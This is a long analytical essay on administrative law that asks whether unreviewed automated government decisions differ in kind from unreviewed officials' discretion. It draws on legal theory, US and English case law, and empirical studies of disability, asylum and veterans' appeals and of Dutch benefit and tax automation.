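# Whether unreviewed automated decisions differ in kind from unreviewed administrative discretion

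## Discretion, automated decisions and review

Administrative decisions are those that public bodies make about particular people and cases, such as who gets a benefit or a visa, whose tax return an inspector examines, or which shop must close. Officials make many of these decisions using their own judgment, and software now makes or prepares many of them. A judge, a senior official or an auditor may later review and correct a decision, but often nobody does. Some scholars think unreviewed decisions by software create a new kind of problem, for which administrative law (the law on how public bodies decide) has no ready answer, while others see the old problem of unchecked officials, now using new tools.

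Suppose a tenant applies for housing benefit. The scheme pays anyone whose monthly income is below a limit, and the agency must exclude any "exceptional" payment from that income. The tenant's employer underpaid her for half a year and then paid all it owed in one month, which took her over the limit. The agency counts the back pay as ordinary income and refuses her claim. It could have reached that refusal in four ways.

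| | Someone else examines the refusal | Nobody else examines it |
|---|---|---|
| An official refuses | A caseworker reads the file and decides that back pay is not exceptional. A tribunal reads the file again and can reverse the refusal. | The same caseworker refuses on the same ground. The tenant does not appeal, and no superior opens the file. |
| Software refuses | A program adds up the payroll data, finds a total above the limit and issues the letter. A tribunal looks at the case and can reverse the refusal. | The same program issues the same letter. Nobody looks at the case or at the program. |

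Each row shows what review adds, and the dispute is over whether it adds the same thing for software as for officials. Each column compares software with officials, which is useful for the separate question of which of them wrongly refuses more people.

An invented example shows how far apart the two questions are. Suppose officials wrongly refuse ten claims in a hundred and a tribunal would correct five of them, while software wrongly refuses four and the tribunal would correct two. The software then leaves fewer people wrongly refused, with or without review. Without review, five people refused by officials and two refused by the software lose a remedy, so the lack of review harms fewer people under the software but the same proportion, half, of those wrongly refused. These figures don't show whether a tribunal is the right safeguard for software.

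### What discretion is

Legal writers often quote the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis, who held in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that officials have discretion wherever the "effective limits" on their power still allow them "a choice among possible courses of action or inaction". "Inaction" covers the caseworker who never gets round to the tenant's file and the police officer who lets a driver go. Because Davis refers to "effective" limits, a caseworker who ignores the rule on exceptional payments, knowing that nobody will check, has discretion on his wording even though the law gives her none.

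That breadth suited Davis, who wanted to find where officials do injustice to individuals. But it makes comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions awkward, because discretion then grows by definition whenever review shrinks. A narrower definition separates discretion from review by limiting discretion to an official's freedom to choose among lawful courses of action or inaction. Under this definition, the caseworker who ignores the rule is acting unlawfully, whether or not anyone stops her.

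Discretion can arise at different points in one decision. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a local health authority that oversees fruit vendors and, on finding rotten fruit, may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local newspaper. The official must first judge whether the fruit is rotten, a word the law does not define, and then choose one of the three responses. Legal systems treat these two steps differently. According to Covilla, German law readily accepts discretion over the response but allows officials latitude in judging the conditions only in specific cases. The housing scheme leaves room only at the first step, where somebody must judge whether back pay is exceptional, and the law then fixes the result.

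Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, separated three things that people mean when they say an official has discretion. He did so in *The Model of Rules* (1967), largely with military and sporting examples:

- Judgment is needed. A lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men, and the sergeant has to work out who they are.
- The official has the last word. An umpire rules that the runner reached second base before the ball, and no one can overturn the ruling.
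- No standard binds. The lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men he likes.

Dworkin called only the last of these discretion in a strong sense. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the umpire's case "discretion as finality", which is apt because the umpire is free from review but still bound by the rule. The call depends on whether the runner beat the ball, so an umpire who decides by the colour of the runner's shirt has got it wrong, even though the call stands.

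Conversely, an official who is given no standards for a choice can still have that choice reviewed. The sergeant may pick any five men, but the lieutenant can look over the list and change it. According to the MIT notes, Dworkin accepted that people may criticize the sergeant's choice, but only by standards that did not come with the order.

In the housing case, the caseworker has discretion in the judgment sense, because she must use judgment to apply the word "exceptional". If the tenant never appeals, she also has the last word in practice, but she never has discretion in the strong sense. The lack of checks on these refusals does not entitle the agency to refuse whomever it likes, and this is equally true in both rows of the grid.

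The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already explained why a final decision can be wrong. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a game whose players at first keep the score themselves and later appoint an official scorer. From then on only the scorer's rulings count, so in a sense "the score is what the scorer says it is". But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. He may be drunk, or honestly mistaken, and record a run when the batsman never moved. That ruling is still final, even though it is wrong. A right of appeal does not remove the problem, since appeals have to stop somewhere and the person who decides the last one is fallible too.

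Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses, so it would make no sense to complain that the scorer was wrong. He adds that one game can turn into the other. Players are still playing cricket if the scorer makes a few plainly bad rulings, but not if such rulings become frequent or the scorer gives up the scoring rule. The same could happen to the housing scheme. An agency that occasionally miscounts back pay is still running the scheme the legislature enacted, but one that miscounts it for every claimant over many years, with no correction, is in effect running another scheme, whether caseworkers or a program did the counting.

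Kristan disputes the distinction in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, arguing that it leads to a contradiction because it would sometimes be legally correct to do what is not legally correct. He considers three ways to resolve this and finds that none of them supports Hart. The problem seems hardest for supreme courts, whose rulings everyone else must carry out. It is less pressing for a benefit refusal, where one person misjudges the claim and another withholds the money because the refusal stands. These are different acts, so it is not odd to say that the caseworker was wrong to refuse the claim and the finance clerk was right to withhold the money.

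### What counts as an automated decision

The software in the bottom row of the grid could be of several types, and a good argument against one type is often weak against another.

The simplest automated systems follow fixed if-then rules. Somebody writes a rule, such as one rejecting any claim where income exceeds the limit, and the program applies it to every file. Lawyers often call the more elaborate versions expert systems. Rule-based systems have been used for decades. The sociologist Albert Reiss, in a 1970 review of Davis's *Discretionary Justice*, quotes its description of how the American Social Security Administration handled old-age and survivors' claims. According to Davis, the answers had become so settled that "computers do most of the work", and staff dealt with the few disputes. He offered this as an example of good administration.

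To build a statistical model, developers instead feed a training procedure thousands of past claims with their outcomes, and the procedure finds the combination of features that best predicts the outcome. The model might give a 70 per cent probability that the tenant's claim is invalid, even though nobody wrote a rule about back pay. The agency still has to decide what to do with that number, and might refuse or investigate every claim that scores above some cut-off.

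Language models, the newest of the three, are statistical models trained on text to produce text. Given the tenant's letter explaining the back pay, a language model could draft a refusal with reasons. Covilla thinks language models are useful for drafting and for routine parts of the work, as a complement to human decision-makers.

Definitions of automated decision-making also differ in how much the official may still do. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes any process that produces a decision directly or produces information on which a person then decides. *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (New Zealand Law Commission, 2026) is broader still and includes technology that assists decision-making. European data protection law, by contrast, keeps its stricter rules for decisions that are solely automated and have legal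 or similarly serious effects. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023) also treats a decision as automated only when the computer makes the ultimate decision, not when an algorithm merely recommends something or directs attention to it.

An official can be present and contribute nothing to a decision, so a definition of automated decisions has to depend on what the official does rather than on job title. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report from about 2018, cites Wagner and colleagues on officials who "rubber stamp" what the software has prepared because they lack the time, the context or the skill to judge the case. Some follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny, also makes officials more likely to follow it. An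 automated decision is therefore an outcome for a person or case that software produces when no official judges the case or an official only passes the output on. If a caseworker sees the 70 per cent score, reads the tenant's letter and makes up her own mind, the decision is not automated.

Courts have also found the notion of a decision hard to define. Paul Daly's blog post *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (Administrative Law Matters) discusses *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an Australian case in which the majority held that a computer-generated letter was not a "decision" because no "mental process of reaching a conclusion" lay behind it. Applied strictly, that reasoning could leave the tenant with nothing to appeal against, if her right of appeal is a right to challenge a decision. Daly points out that a statute expressly authorising automation would undercut the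 argument. Whether software exercises any discretion of its own is also disputed, and McCann argues that it does not.

### Forms of review

Review means that someone other than the decision-maker examines a decision and has the power to correct it or have it corrected. Forms of review differ in who starts them and what the reviewer can change.

On an appeal, which the tenant has to start, a tribunal or a senior official looks at the claim afresh and can usually replace the refusal with an award. The tenant also has to start judicial review, in which a court decides whether the agency acted lawfully. If the court finds against the agency, it will normally send the case back for a new decision. An internal quality check needs no complaint, because a supervisor pulls a sample of files each month, including files of people who never objected, and reopens the badly decided ones. Auditors examine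 how an agency spends its money or runs a program and report to the legislature or to the agency's head. An ombudsman investigates complaints of bad administration and in many countries can only recommend a remedy, but this still counts as review where agencies generally comply.

Reiss observed that doctors and teachers also exercise judgment that ordinarily only their peers can review, and that a bad teacher may do an adolescent more lasting harm than a blow from a policeman.

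Not every kind of accountability is review. Cobbe and colleagues use a list by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who distinguishes accountability to elected representatives, to courts, to auditors and regulators, to professional peers, and to civil society and individuals. A newspaper that exposes the agency's treatment of back pay may achieve more than any tribunal, but it has no power to award the tenant her benefit or to order anyone else to award it.

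The same scholars want records that permit review of both individual decisions and the process as a whole. Case-by-case review corrects one person's decision but leaves the underlying rule or practice unchanged, so the agency can refuse the tenant's neighbour on the same ground a month after she wins her appeal. Systemic review examines the rule, software or practice behind many decisions. An auditor might find the faulty treatment of back pay in the program or the staff manual and have the agency change it. The distinction complicates the right-hand column of the grid, because an auditor may have checked a program line by line even if nobody reviewed the individual refusals it produced.

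Davis valued review but did not think it was enough. He wanted agencies to confine discretion with rules, structure it by working in the open, and check it through supervision and review, each to the best degree rather than the greatest possible. Reiss complained that Davis never explained how to find that degree. The law professor Frank Remington was more favorable in his own 1969 review of *Discretionary Justice*. He highlighted Davis's claim that police, welfare agencies and parole boards commit injustices that neither formal hearings nor judicial review can cure, and he connected it with the growing calls at the time for ombudsmen and civilian review boards. Doubt about whether courts are the right safeguard for mass decisions therefore arose from the decisions of human officials, before anyone worried about algorithms.

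A decision is unreviewable when the law does not allow review, as when a statute bars appeals, and unreviewed when nobody has reviewed it, whether or not the law allows it. If the tenant had missed the deadline for appeal, the refusal she received would have been reviewable until then but unreviewed throughout.

Much automated decision-making in Britain seems to be open to review but unreviewed. By 2025 the register of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, listed 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making, and the charity warns in *Public law litigation in the automated state* of a lack of judicial scrutiny. The figure leaves out tools the charity has not recorded and does not show how many decisions the tools affect. The shortage of court cases does not by itself set software apart, since it would have to be compared with the share of officials' decisions that reach a court.

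### When a difference is one of kind

The Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, included public sector automated decision-making in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, the reasoning is that public law developed to hold human officials to account and that judicial review is not well suited to scrutinising automated decisions. This comes close to claiming that automated decisions differ in kind from human ones. Cobbe and colleagues, who also start from English law, are more hopeful. They argue that courts already treat decision-making as a process that begins before the decision and continues through to its effects. If agencies keep proper records while they commission, build and use the software, reviewers will have records to examine. The two views may be compatible, because a court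 that sees only a letter and a score will struggle whatever its doctrines are. Whether they really conflict depends on what a difference in kind would be.

To count as a difference in kind, a difference between unreviewed automated decisions and unreviewed administrative discretion must come from automation itself, be absent from every arrangement of officials, and change which safeguard is needed. This is a working test with no standing in law.

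The difference must come from automation itself, not from a change that happens to coincide with it. If an agency dismisses its quality-checking team in the month it installs the software, more refusals will go unreviewed, but the dismissals are the cause, since the agency could have kept the team and still used the software.

The comparison with officials is harder to define. An agency could give two hundred clerks a checklist that requires refusal for any income above the limit, and forbid them to consider whether a payment is exceptional. The tenant would get the same letter she got from the program. McCann notes that governments used algorithms before they had computers, in tax formulae for example. If the comparison includes every imaginable arrangement, nothing would pass the test, because people could work through any program by hand given enough clerks, paper and centuries. If it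 includes only the agency's present staffing, a difference in kind could vanish with the next reorganisation. The sensible comparison is with arrangements that governments have run, or could run with staff and time they might plausibly have.

*Pintarich* shows how automated decisions can differ from official discretion without requiring a different safeguard. Automation removes the mental process that an official who actually judges a case goes through. But if Daly is right that express authorisation in a statute largely solves this problem, the remedy is better-drafted legislation, and a tribunal can go on examining refusals much as it did before.

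A large enough difference in degree can also call for a new safeguard. A town with ten thousand cars a day needs traffic lights that a village with ten carts does not, whether or not cars differ in kind from carts. This limits what the test can settle, because automated decisions might fail it on every count and still need rules that officials' decisions do not. The test does help in choosing a remedy. Where software differs from officials only in degree, more of a known safeguard may be enough, such as a bigger audit sample or a free appeal for the tenant. If the difference is one of kind, an agency could go on adding appeal officers and auditors for years without closing the gap.

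## How much official discretion goes unreviewed

Whether software removes a check on government depends on how much review officials' decisions received before. Courts, tribunals and auditors review only a small share of those decisions. Sometimes the law bars review, but more often it allows review and nobody brings a case or audits the decision. The best evidence on both situations comes from the United States, because researchers there have obtained the records of hundreds of thousands of decisions.

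### Decisions that courts will not review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people harmed by a federal agency's action challenge it in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), courts strongly presume that Congress wants such review. But the Act makes exceptions for actions that another statute bars courts from reviewing and for actions "committed to agency discretion by law". The second exception puzzled lawyers because the same Act tells courts to set aside any "abuse of discretion", which a court can hardly do without reviewing how the agency used its discretion.

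The Supreme Court held in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a highway through a park in Memphis, that the discretion exception covers only statutes so broad that a court has "no law to apply". The highway statute forbade the Secretary of Transportation to approve such a road unless no feasible alternative existed, so judges had a standard for reviewing his decision. Where a statute sets no standard, as with the order to Dworkin's sergeant, a court that imposed a different choice would be making the agency's decision for it.

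Fourteen years later, in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception to a very large group of decisions. Prisoners facing death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for warnings on the drugs' labels, seizure of the drugs from the prisons, and prosecutions. They argued that the agency had never approved the drugs for executions, that nobody had tested them for that purpose, and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA's Commissioner refused, saying he doubted that he had jurisdiction and could decline to act anyway, because the agency generally took enforcement action in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. A federal appeals court found the refusal reviewable and irrational, noting that the agency did regulate the drugs that vets use to put animals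 to sleep, but the Supreme Court reversed.

In his majority opinion, Justice Rehnquist told courts to presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. He reasoned that the agency must judge not only whether somebody broke a rule, but also whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere. It can't pursue every technical violation, and it knows its own workload better than a judge does. An agency that declines to act is usually not exercising coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, whereas one that acts gives the court something definite to examine. Rehnquist also compared the refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which American law has long left to the executive.

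The argument from scarce resources is the most persuasive of these, at least where the same inspectors must handle thousands of complaints. It does not justify dropping a case for a bribe, and Justice Brennan, who joined the majority, wrote that the presumption would not protect such a decision. The argument about coercion is weaker because it concerns only the company or state that the agency might have acted against, and not the people whom enforcement would have protected, who in this case feared an agonising death.

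The presumption has limits. Ten years earlier, in *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, the Court had allowed review of the Secretary of Labor's refusal to challenge a union election, because the statute said that he "shall" sue if he found probable cause of a violation. The *Heckler* majority also left open whether courts could review an agency's refusal to act solely because it thinks it lacks jurisdiction, or a general policy so extreme that the agency abandons its statutory duties. Brennan added refusals to enforce an agency's own valid regulations and refusals that violate constitutional rights. He thought courts could fairly presume that Congress wanted no review of the isolated refusals that "hundreds of agencies" make every day. *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* (Sunstein, 1985) set out further grounds on which courts might still examine a failure to act.

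Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but rejected the presumption. He would have reviewed the refusal with deference, as courts review other agency action, and upheld it because the agency had more pressing problems and the alleged mislabelling affected only about 200 people. He also pointed out that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to explain itself when it denies a written request. The prisoners did receive an explanation, but no one had the power to test it, which shows that a decision can come with reasons and still be unreviewable.

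The Congressional Research Service lists other decisions that fall under the same exception, such as how an agency divides a lump sum from Congress, or the CIA director's dismissal of an employee in the national interest. It also stresses that the Court calls the exception narrow. The exception is narrow in the number of legal categories it covers, but one category can include a great many decisions. Non-enforcement, for example, includes every complaint an agency sets aside. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, counts enforcement among the legal grey holes that American law created on purpose. These are areas that law reaches poorly or not at all.

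*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) also makes it difficult to challenge a pattern of refusals. Conservationists argued that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage Utah land that it had a duty to keep suitable for designation as wilderness. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a court can compel an agency to act only where the agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. The Bureau had to protect the land, but the law let it choose how. The Court relied on its 1990 statement that nobody may seek the "wholesale improvement" of a government programme in court.

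Under *Heckler* and *Norton*, someone harmed by lax enforcement usually can't get a court to review a single refusal to enforce, because that decision is discretionary, or a general pattern of lax enforcement, because that is not a discrete action. Review is available only if Congress has given the agency firm instructions or the agency has written its neglect down as a policy.

Visa refusals come closest to complete immunity from court review. American consular officers abroad decide who gets a visa, and under the doctrine of consular non-reviewability, courts generally will not review a refusal. The one narrow exception is for refusals that burden an American citizen's constitutional rights, and even then the government need only cite a reason that is legitimate on its face and given in good faith.

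*Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) shows how little that exception covers. A consular officer in El Salvador refused an immigrant visa to Luis Asencio-Cordero, whose wife, Sandra Muñoz, is an American citizen. The officer cited only a provision on people who seek to enter the country for unlawful activity. The couple suspected that the officer had taken Asencio-Cordero's tattoos as signs of membership in the gang MS-13, and they denied that he was a member. The government did not confirm that it believed he was one until the couple's lawsuit was under way, nearly three years after the refusal. The Supreme Court held that a citizen has no fundamental liberty interest in a foreign spouse's admission to the country, so the exception did not apply and no court would decide whether the officer had misread the tattoos. State Department rules do provide for a senior officer to review refusals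 of immigrant visas, but not for review by anyone outside the department.

English courts have been more willing to examine a refusal to act. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers near London complained about the prices that the national milk board paid them. The statute allowed the minister to send such complaints to a committee of investigation and seemed to leave the choice to him, and he declined. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the purposes of the Act, which it inferred from the statute as a whole, and sent the matter back to him to consider properly. An American court following *Heckler* might well have found no law to apply in such permissive wording. The committee eventually took the farmers' side, but the government declined to follow its advice.

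### Disability claims that stop before court

American law allows several rounds of review for benefit refusals. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people whose medical condition keeps them from substantial work. A state agency makes the first decision for the SSA, mostly from the file. A claimant who loses can usually ask another examiner at the state agency to reconsider, and can then request a hearing before an administrative law judge. These judges work for the SSA but have strong job protection, and they decide the claim afresh. A claimant who loses at the hearing can appeal to the SSA's Appeals Council and then to a federal district court. The claimant has to request each review, normally within sixty days.

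Most first claims fail, and far fewer people are still pursuing them by the time they reach court. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) reports that about 1,500 SSA judges disposed of more than 750,000 cases in 2018, or about 500 each, which is two every working day. In a 2016 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus found that about 18,000 claimants a year went on to federal court. Courts sent back around 45 per cent of those cases.

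Together, the two figures give roughly one court case for every forty cases the judges disposed of. This estimate is crude, because the figures come from different years and many claimants won at their hearing and had nothing to appeal. But even if the judges had allowed half the claims, fewer than one losing claimant in twenty would have reached a court. The estimate also leaves out everyone who gave up before the hearing.

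The 45 per cent figure can't be applied to the other refusals. Claimants and their lawyers tend to appeal the cases they expect to win, which raises the error rate among appealed cases. But Ho, Marcus and Ray note that many people with good claims never appeal, because they have no lawyer or can't bear the cost. People who win have no reason to appeal, so the courts almost never see a benefit that a judge granted by mistake. The safest conclusion is that the absence of an appeal is poor evidence that a decision was right. In research on veterans' claims that Ho, Marcus and Ray cite, errors were about as common among unappealed decisions as among all decisions.

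By the early 2000s, according to the same report, the SSA had found that courts and appeal bodies kept returning its judges' decisions for much the same reasons, and that these returns had not significantly changed how the judges worked.

Review is limited even though the choice of judge makes a large difference. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that a typical claim's chance of being allowed could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which SSA judge heard it. The estimate adjusted for characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices that might explain the differences.

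SSA judges work under time pressure. One told GAO, "If productivity increases, quality decreases." In 2013 SSA capped the cases a judge could decide at 960 a year, or nearly four every working day, presumably because some judges had been deciding more.

### The luck of the draw in asylum cases

The best-known study of differences between adjudicators is *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag. They collected about 133,000 decisions by asylum officers, who interview applicants, and 140,000 by immigration judges, who hold formal hearings. Because the outcome of a claim depends heavily on conditions in the country the applicant fled, they compared each officer or judge with colleagues in the same office who decided claims from the same country.

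Asylum grant rates still varied widely between adjudicators. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. In one regional asylum office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants, while others approved as many as 68 per cent. Female immigration judges granted asylum in about 54 per cent of their cases and male judges in about 37 per cent.

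Claims from one country vary a great deal in strength, but those differences should largely even out over many cases, provided that the office does not steer strong claims to particular judges. The figures can't show whether the judge who granted 88 per cent was too generous, the one who granted 5 per cent was too harsh, or both, but it is hard to believe that both were applying the same law correctly.

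GAO found a similar pattern in immigration court decisions from 2008 to 2014. After adjusting for nationality, legal representation and other factors, it estimated in 2016 that the gap between judges for a comparable applicant was around fifty percentage points.

David Hausman found in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (2016) that appeals did little to reduce the differences between immigration judges, even though the harshest judges should be reversed most often. Harsher judges tended to order people deported early, before they had found a lawyer, and people without lawyers seldom appealed. Ho, Marcus and Ray add that detention affects who appeals, however flawed the order. The judges whose decisions most needed review could therefore receive less of it, without intending to or breaking any rule.

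The realistic comparison for a program is with a whole staff of officials who differ widely from one another, many of them short of time, rather than with one careful official applying the law as the legislature meant it. In surveys that GAO published in 2008, 65 per cent of asylum officers said they had too little time to decide cases thoroughly, and 82 per cent of immigration judges described lack of time as a difficulty.

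### Control inside the agency

Officials whose decisions no court reviews may still have to answer to supervisors, legislators, inspectors and the press. On this view, counting court cases greatly understates how closely others watch officials.

The American administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw made the argument most fully, in work on benefit programmes that began in the 1970s. In a 1974 report for the Administrative Conference, he called appeals "mysteriously selective" and recommended that agencies regularly check random samples of their own decisions. A sample includes people who never complained and people who won when they should have lost. It also helps separate chance mistakes from repeated ones. Mashaw saw a drawback in checking every file, because an agency that corrects each error is under less pressure to find out why errors keep happening. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983),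 a study of the SSA's disability programme, argued that fair decisions on such a scale depend mainly on an agency's internal organisation and only a little on the courts. According to *The New Due Process* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, forthcoming 2027), Mashaw located due process in the design, oversight and continuous improvement of the system that decides claims.

This criticism of appeals fits the evidence from disability and asylum cases well, but few people had rigorously tested whether internal control works better before a team that included Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, studied the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board decides claims by veterans whom the Department of Veterans Affairs has refused disability compensation and other benefits. Veterans who lose there can go on to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims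 system*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, some 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year, and a disputed claim took seven years on average to resolve.

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme. A computer drew a random sample of the judges' draft decisions, and a team of experienced staff attorneys read each one. This seemed at first to be the kind of check that Mashaw had recommended. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The Board said the programme would measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

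The random draw made it possible to test that promise. Because chance alone decided which drafts the attorneys read, any later difference between the selected and unselected cases should reflect the effect of the review. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared how often veterans appealed the two groups of decisions and how often the court returned them. Their records covered nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, of which the attorneys had reviewed between 5 and 10 per cent. The review had no appreciable effect on either measure, and there were enough cases to detect a sizeable benefit.

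The main explanation is how the Board counted errors. For more than a decade it told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate, which means that its attorneys recorded errors in only five to nine drafts out of a hundred. Suppose they object to six drafts in a hundred and the judges correct all six. The court will then send back at most six fewer cases. If the court would have objected to forty of the hundred, at least thirty-four still go out uncorrected. In practice, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error.

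Part of that gap has an innocent explanation. Veterans appeal the decisions that look most vulnerable, and a returned case only has to be decided again, so the veteran may still lose. In *VA Disability Benefits*, GAO testimony to Congress, Curda (2023) also explains that the Board's reviewers look only for errors they consider "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' independence. The court often returns a case because the judge explained the findings inadequately, which is something reasonable lawyers can disagree about.

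But Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. A stricter standard would have caught more errors and lowered the Board's published accuracy rate. David Ames, who co-wrote the study and had run the quality review office, said the office had used some of the Board's best attorneys to produce "an essentially arbitrary number".

The programme may not count as review in the strict sense, since a reviewer must have power to correct a decision or have it corrected. In the later procedure, as Curda describes it, the review team can write to the judge about an error only if its chief and most of its members agree that there is one. The judge may then follow their advice, ignore it or ask the Board's chief counsel to withdraw the finding. Even if the chief counsel upholds the finding, the judge decides whether to change anything.

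The experiment is limited evidence against Mashaw. It compared drafts that the attorneys read with drafts that they didn't, so it could not detect whether judges took more care over every case because any draft might be selected for review. It also covers only one agency, whose managers had a reason to prefer lenient checks. Ho, Marcus and Ray mention evidence from the SSA that better use of data can raise output while maintaining or even improving quality. That evidence comes partly from Gerald Ray, who held a senior post in the SSA's appeals operation, and it lacks the random comparison that makes the veterans' study convincing.

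Internal control can also push officials towards worse decisions. In 1984 a federal court criticised an SSA programme of reviewing judges' decisions for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", and suggested that the agency might have used it to reduce the number of successful claims rather than to improve decisions. Judges who knew that generous colleagues attracted scrutiny had a reason to refuse borderline claims. More supervision therefore does not always help claimants, because its effect depends largely on what the supervisors look for.

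GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) criticised the department for never checking whether its adjudicators decided similar cases in the same way, although it accepted that equally competent adjudicators could reach different results on the same evidence. It also found weaknesses in how the Board drew its samples and calculated its accuracy rate. By the time of GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), the department had taken steps to correct those weaknesses, so outside pressure had some effect on how the Board measured its work.

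Congress monitored the Board of Veterans' Appeals, but it relied heavily on the Board's own accuracy figure to judge the quality of its work. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* reports that the Board increased its output from 52,661 cases in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, a rise of 62 per cent, and still claimed 94 per cent accuracy. In 2017, some 100 of its staff attorneys had written to congressional committees that they had lost confidence in its management. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used quality review to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

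So the evidence supports Mashaw's diagnosis better than it supports trust in agencies' existing checks. Officials beyond the reach of courts often have supervisors and auditors, but that alone does not show that anyone finds and corrects their mistakes. At the Board, nearly fifteen years of regular checking made no measurable difference to the outcomes it was supposed to improve. Ames and colleagues recommend combining outside intervention, scrutiny by the people affected and better internal management, and they propose a redesigned quality review based on a pilot that Ames ran at the Board. They don't conclude that courts should take over, since individual appeals have failed in their own way.

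In the newest audit, published in 2023, GAO reported that over three years the court had sent back about 80 per cent of the Board decisions appealed to it. The Board had also lost so much data that the auditors could not verify its accuracy rate for two of the four years they examined. The Board broadly accepted three of GAO's four recommendations but disagreed with the other, which was to study how consistently its judges decide.

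## Where discretion goes when a decision is automated

Immigration judges in the same Miami court could grant asylum at very different rates because each had choices to make. A program that adds up a tenant's payroll data and compares the total with a limit makes no such choices, and it gives the same answer to the same file every time. That consistency doesn't establish that automation removes discretion, or that only arithmetic goes unreviewed when nobody reviews an automated refusal.

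But someone has to decide what the rule covers before a programmer can write it. The housing law requires the agency to exclude any "exceptional" payment but doesn't define the word. The agency could exclude any payment above twice the claimant's usual wage, exclude only payments the employer has labelled as arrears, or send every file with an unusual payment to a caseworker. All three are plausible readings of the law. If the tenant's back pay was less than twice her usual wage and her employer labelled it as arrears, she loses under the first rule and wins under the second. Whoever chooses between those rules decides her claim without knowing about her case, months before she applies.

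### From caseworkers to system designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described this move in 2002. They started from what the American political scientist Michael Lipsky called a "street-level bureaucracy", an agency whose front-line staff deal with the public and must choose how to use their time and money because they never have enough of either.

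*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how large Dutch benefit and tax offices automated their decisions in stages. At first computers only typed up what officials had decided. Later they supplied standard paragraphs of reasons, and then they produced the decisions, while officials entered forms and checked the output. During the 1990s agencies automated form entry too. By then the most important people in the organisation were those who built and adjusted the system, although they "never see an individual case". Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy.

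In 2014 a computer decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit cases. At the tax administration, computers decided about 90 per cent of some 11 million returns a year, leaving about 1.1 million for officials. Child benefit staff received the claims the system had tagged as possible fraud, and those with a foreign element for which the databases held too little information. The system determined which files reached staff, so its designers influenced even the work that people still did. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's staff instruction *Technology Assisted Adjudication (TAA)* similarly leaves technicians the claims that the agency's software cannot process.

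Designers also decide which databases to link, which data to use and which gaps in the legislation they can tolerate. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers work in a separate building and propose changes to the system. They have no formal decision-making power, and managers must approve each change, but in practice the developers steer much of the work. According to Zouridis and colleagues, data analysts also have a lot of freedom. They search tax records for patterns and suggest which returns to check or how to nudge taxpayers towards paying.

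Losing the old discretion was sometimes an improvement. Dutch officials used to give women students smaller grants, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. This was an informal office custom. To automate it, a programmer would have had to write it into the software, where an auditor could in principle find it. In practice, finding it may be hard. In both the child benefit and tax systems, the rules had built up over so many years that even IT experts could not separate them from the rest of the process.

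Some research suggests that front-line discretion survives automation. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found in two Dutch cases that operational staff could still interpret and choose, and that the computer had hidden their discretion rather than moved it. An official who knows which entry on the screen leads to a refusal can choose that entry, and the file will look as if a rule had decided everything. A reviewer who examined only the program would miss this. Bovens and Zouridis's argument is about large agencies that make routine decisions in bulk, and they don't extend it to police, social workers, schools or courts.

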